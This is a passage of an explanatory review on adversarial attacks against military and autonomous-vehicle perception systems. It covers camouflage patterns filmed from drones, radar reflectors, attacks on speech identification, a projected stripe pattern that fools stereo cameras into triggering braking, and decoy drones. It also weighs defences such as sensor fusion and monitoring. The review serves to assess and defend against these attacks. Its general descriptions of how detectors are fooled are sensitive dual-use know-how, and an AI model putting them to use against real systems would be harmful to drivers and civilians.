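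Researchers filmed a Jeep from a drone flying at up to 400 feet and had full access to the three detectors they were trying to fool. Patterns added digitally reduced detection almost to zero. Printed versions disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Military surveillance often takes place from much farther away. They estimate that a pattern viewed from that distance would have to be at least the size of a football field, which is impractical for anything that moves.

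They add that even an attack that succeeds on 99% of frames would let the system identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. At 30 frames per second, a 1% failure rate gives 0.3 detections per second. But the calculation again treats frames as independent, so the real gaps between detections could be much longer.

Simulated reflectors placed on vehicles in radar images lowered a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on such images brought the figure back up to 56%.

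For intercepted speech, the RAND team compared a sophisticated adversarial attack with cruder methods. A speaker-identification system was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings, 70% under the adversarial attack, 56% with added static and 32% at a reduced sampling rate. An enemy might therefore have little reason to use the sophisticated attack, although the comparison is lopsided because that attack was designed to fool transcription systems. It could fool those every time if delivered digitally, but it failed when the team played it aloud and transmitted it by radio. The team cites a newer attack that does work over the air.

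Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different sensors, image resolutions and sampling rates to lower the risk further. A pattern that fools a model at one image scale is unlikely to work at every other scale, and a printed pattern does not affect radar. Disagreement between the models can also alert a human analyst.

This is a good argument for sensors as different as cameras and radio receivers, but the study didn't test a combined system. It also describes adversarial attacks as limited to one kind of sensor, although Tu and colleagues had already simulated a single object that misled a camera-LiDAR detector through both sensors. The re-tests of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's voting-layers defence showed that using several resolutions doesn't give complete protection either.

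The report's own case study shows that sensors can fail together without an attacker. In March 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, radar and LiDAR killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, and discarded the record of her movements each time. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote might have failed too. Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking each object over time, even when its label changes.

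Their conclusion covers only attempts to hide. They left decoys for later work, along with attacks by someone who has already broken into the computer network.

### Should training data be open or secret?

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, are optimistic for a different reason. They propose weapons that follow human targeting orders but abort a strike if they unexpectedly recognise a protected symbol, such as a red cross. An enemy might try to disguise the symbol so that the weapon misses it, or display a false one for protection. Galliott and Scholz argue that sharing code and realistic images of the symbol worldwide would let people keep testing and hardening the classifiers. It would also make the technology cheaper for poorer countries.

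Galliott and Scholz rely on the October 2017 reply by Lu and colleagues to show that altered symbols pose a limited danger, but by the time their own article appeared, two further papers had shown physical signs that fooled detectors. Galliott and Scholz acknowledge that more research is needed, and they present no experiment on shared images. The evidence on varied training data suggests that such images would help with unusual angles and weather but do little against optimised changes. Open testing could still expose weaknesses that more images would not fix.

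Their proposal also has an advantage that doesn't depend on robustness. If the classifier misses a red cross, the weapon carries out an order it would have carried out without the classifier. The outcome is therefore no worse, unless commanders check targets less carefully because they trust the classifier. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI that selects targets.

Zhang and colleagues give the opposite advice on openness, urging the military to protect its training data and model parameters. But their experiment suggests that secrecy gives only modest protection. A small image classifier's accuracy fell from 73% without an attack to 8% when the attacker had full access, and to 18% with the least-informed attacker, who knew neither the training data nor the model's design. They caution that results will vary between systems.

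### The case for keeping exposed systems out of use

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights organisation, was much more cautious in a 2018 white paper for the defence community. It advised militaries to avoid machine learning that is exposed to an adversary's input, even indirectly, until researchers understand the attacks better and can defend against them. The paper's examples include a model turtle whose markings made image-recognition systems mistake it for a rifle.

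The EFF described such attacks as typically imperceptible, which fits digital attacks better than physical ones, as the stop-sign experiments show. But the EFF's case doesn't depend on invisible changes. It also warned that classifiers behave unpredictably when they encounter something that wasn't in their training data, and that an enemy who can take control of one automated weapon may be able to take control of every copy. A pattern that fools a widely used model could similarly work against every system that runs it, and an enemy in a war has the motive and resources to look for one.

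This advice would rule out most battlefield uses, because an enemy influences much of what military sensors observe. The EFF accepts this and suggests using AI for logistics, equipment maintenance and defensive cybersecurity instead. Defensive cybersecurity only partly fits the advice, because finding flaws in a military's own software involves little enemy input, but a system that watches a network for intruders receives data from them.

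In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) compared eight kinds of attack on civilian vehicles. They judged sensor input to be the most exposed in practice, because an attacker can use cheap objects or light without any access to the model. In their assessment, an attacker needs little capability to fool a camera but more to fool LiDAR or radar.

The consequences of an attack depend on the vehicle. Gupta and Passerone list 8 to 11 outside cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla's system, compared with 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars for Waymo's. They also note that results are hard to compare because studies use different data, models and measures of success. They recommend measuring collisions and emergency braking as well as detection errors.

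Their evidence that attacks are feasible comes from demonstrations. They also mention two fatal crashes, the Uber one and one in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot, as examples of systems that were not robust enough rather than as attacks.

### Stripes and stereo cameras

The University of Florida finding of September 2026 concerns stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras placed side by side. An object appears in a slightly different position in each picture, and the shift is larger for nearby objects. In the simplest arrangement,

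distance = constant / shift.

Suppose a fence is 20 metres away and shifts by 40 pixels, so the constant is 800. If its posts are 10 pixels apart and all look the same, the software may match a post in one picture with its neighbour in the other. The shift then seems to be 30 or 50 pixels, and the estimated distance becomes 26.7 or 16 metres.

Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving scenario, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle seem close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place could be enough.

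This result is a problem for the optimistic view, because different models share the weakness and exploiting it doesn't require an invisible or elaborate pattern. It doesn't contradict RAND's conclusion, which concerned hiding objects from a distance. A LiDAR or radar that measures distance independently might also expose the error. The team tested its work in simulations and on a real vehicle at a controlled site, not on public roads. The university's account gives no success rates.

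Ordinary fences can cause the same error, so the weakness is worth fixing even if nobody exploits it. The team changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to those patterns. Rampazzi contrasts these changes with adding more data or using "a more fancy AI model", which would not remove the cause.

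### Decoys and recorded attacks

Deception is already routine in war, though much of it is simple. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes Russia's use of unarmed drones that resemble armed ones on radar. Maurin cites media reports that these decoys make up half of the drones in swarms launched at Ukraine. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500, which makes it affordable to shoot down the decoys.

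These decoys work without fooling a neural network, because they can exhaust air defences run by people. Maurin, who served at a command post in Ukraine and founded a company that develops decoys, says that their effect on automated classifiers is a hypothesis that hasn't been observed in battle. A classifier could learn to recognise a known decoy from confirmed examples. But if a decoy and an armed drone produce the same radar signal, even a deeper or better-trained network can't tell them apart without information from another source. RAND's conclusion doesn't cover this threat.

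There is less evidence of real attacks on machine learning than the number of demonstrations might suggest. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases and found that academics without malicious intent had carried out some of them, sometimes against systems in use. In other cases, an attacker would have had a clear motive and the ability to attack, but there might be no confirmed attack.

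Gradient-based attacks seem to be especially rare outside research. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify any real attacker who used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion, but it relies on the same researchers, so it adds little independent evidence. It describes simple changes made without knowledge of the model as the more practical threat.

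*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of people who work with machine learning, did find real cases of both evasion and poisoning, though they were less common than ordinary security incidents. The true number may be higher, since defenders have nothing to notice when a hiding attack succeeds. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring military AI for unusual patterns of failure, because an attack is easy to train against once found.
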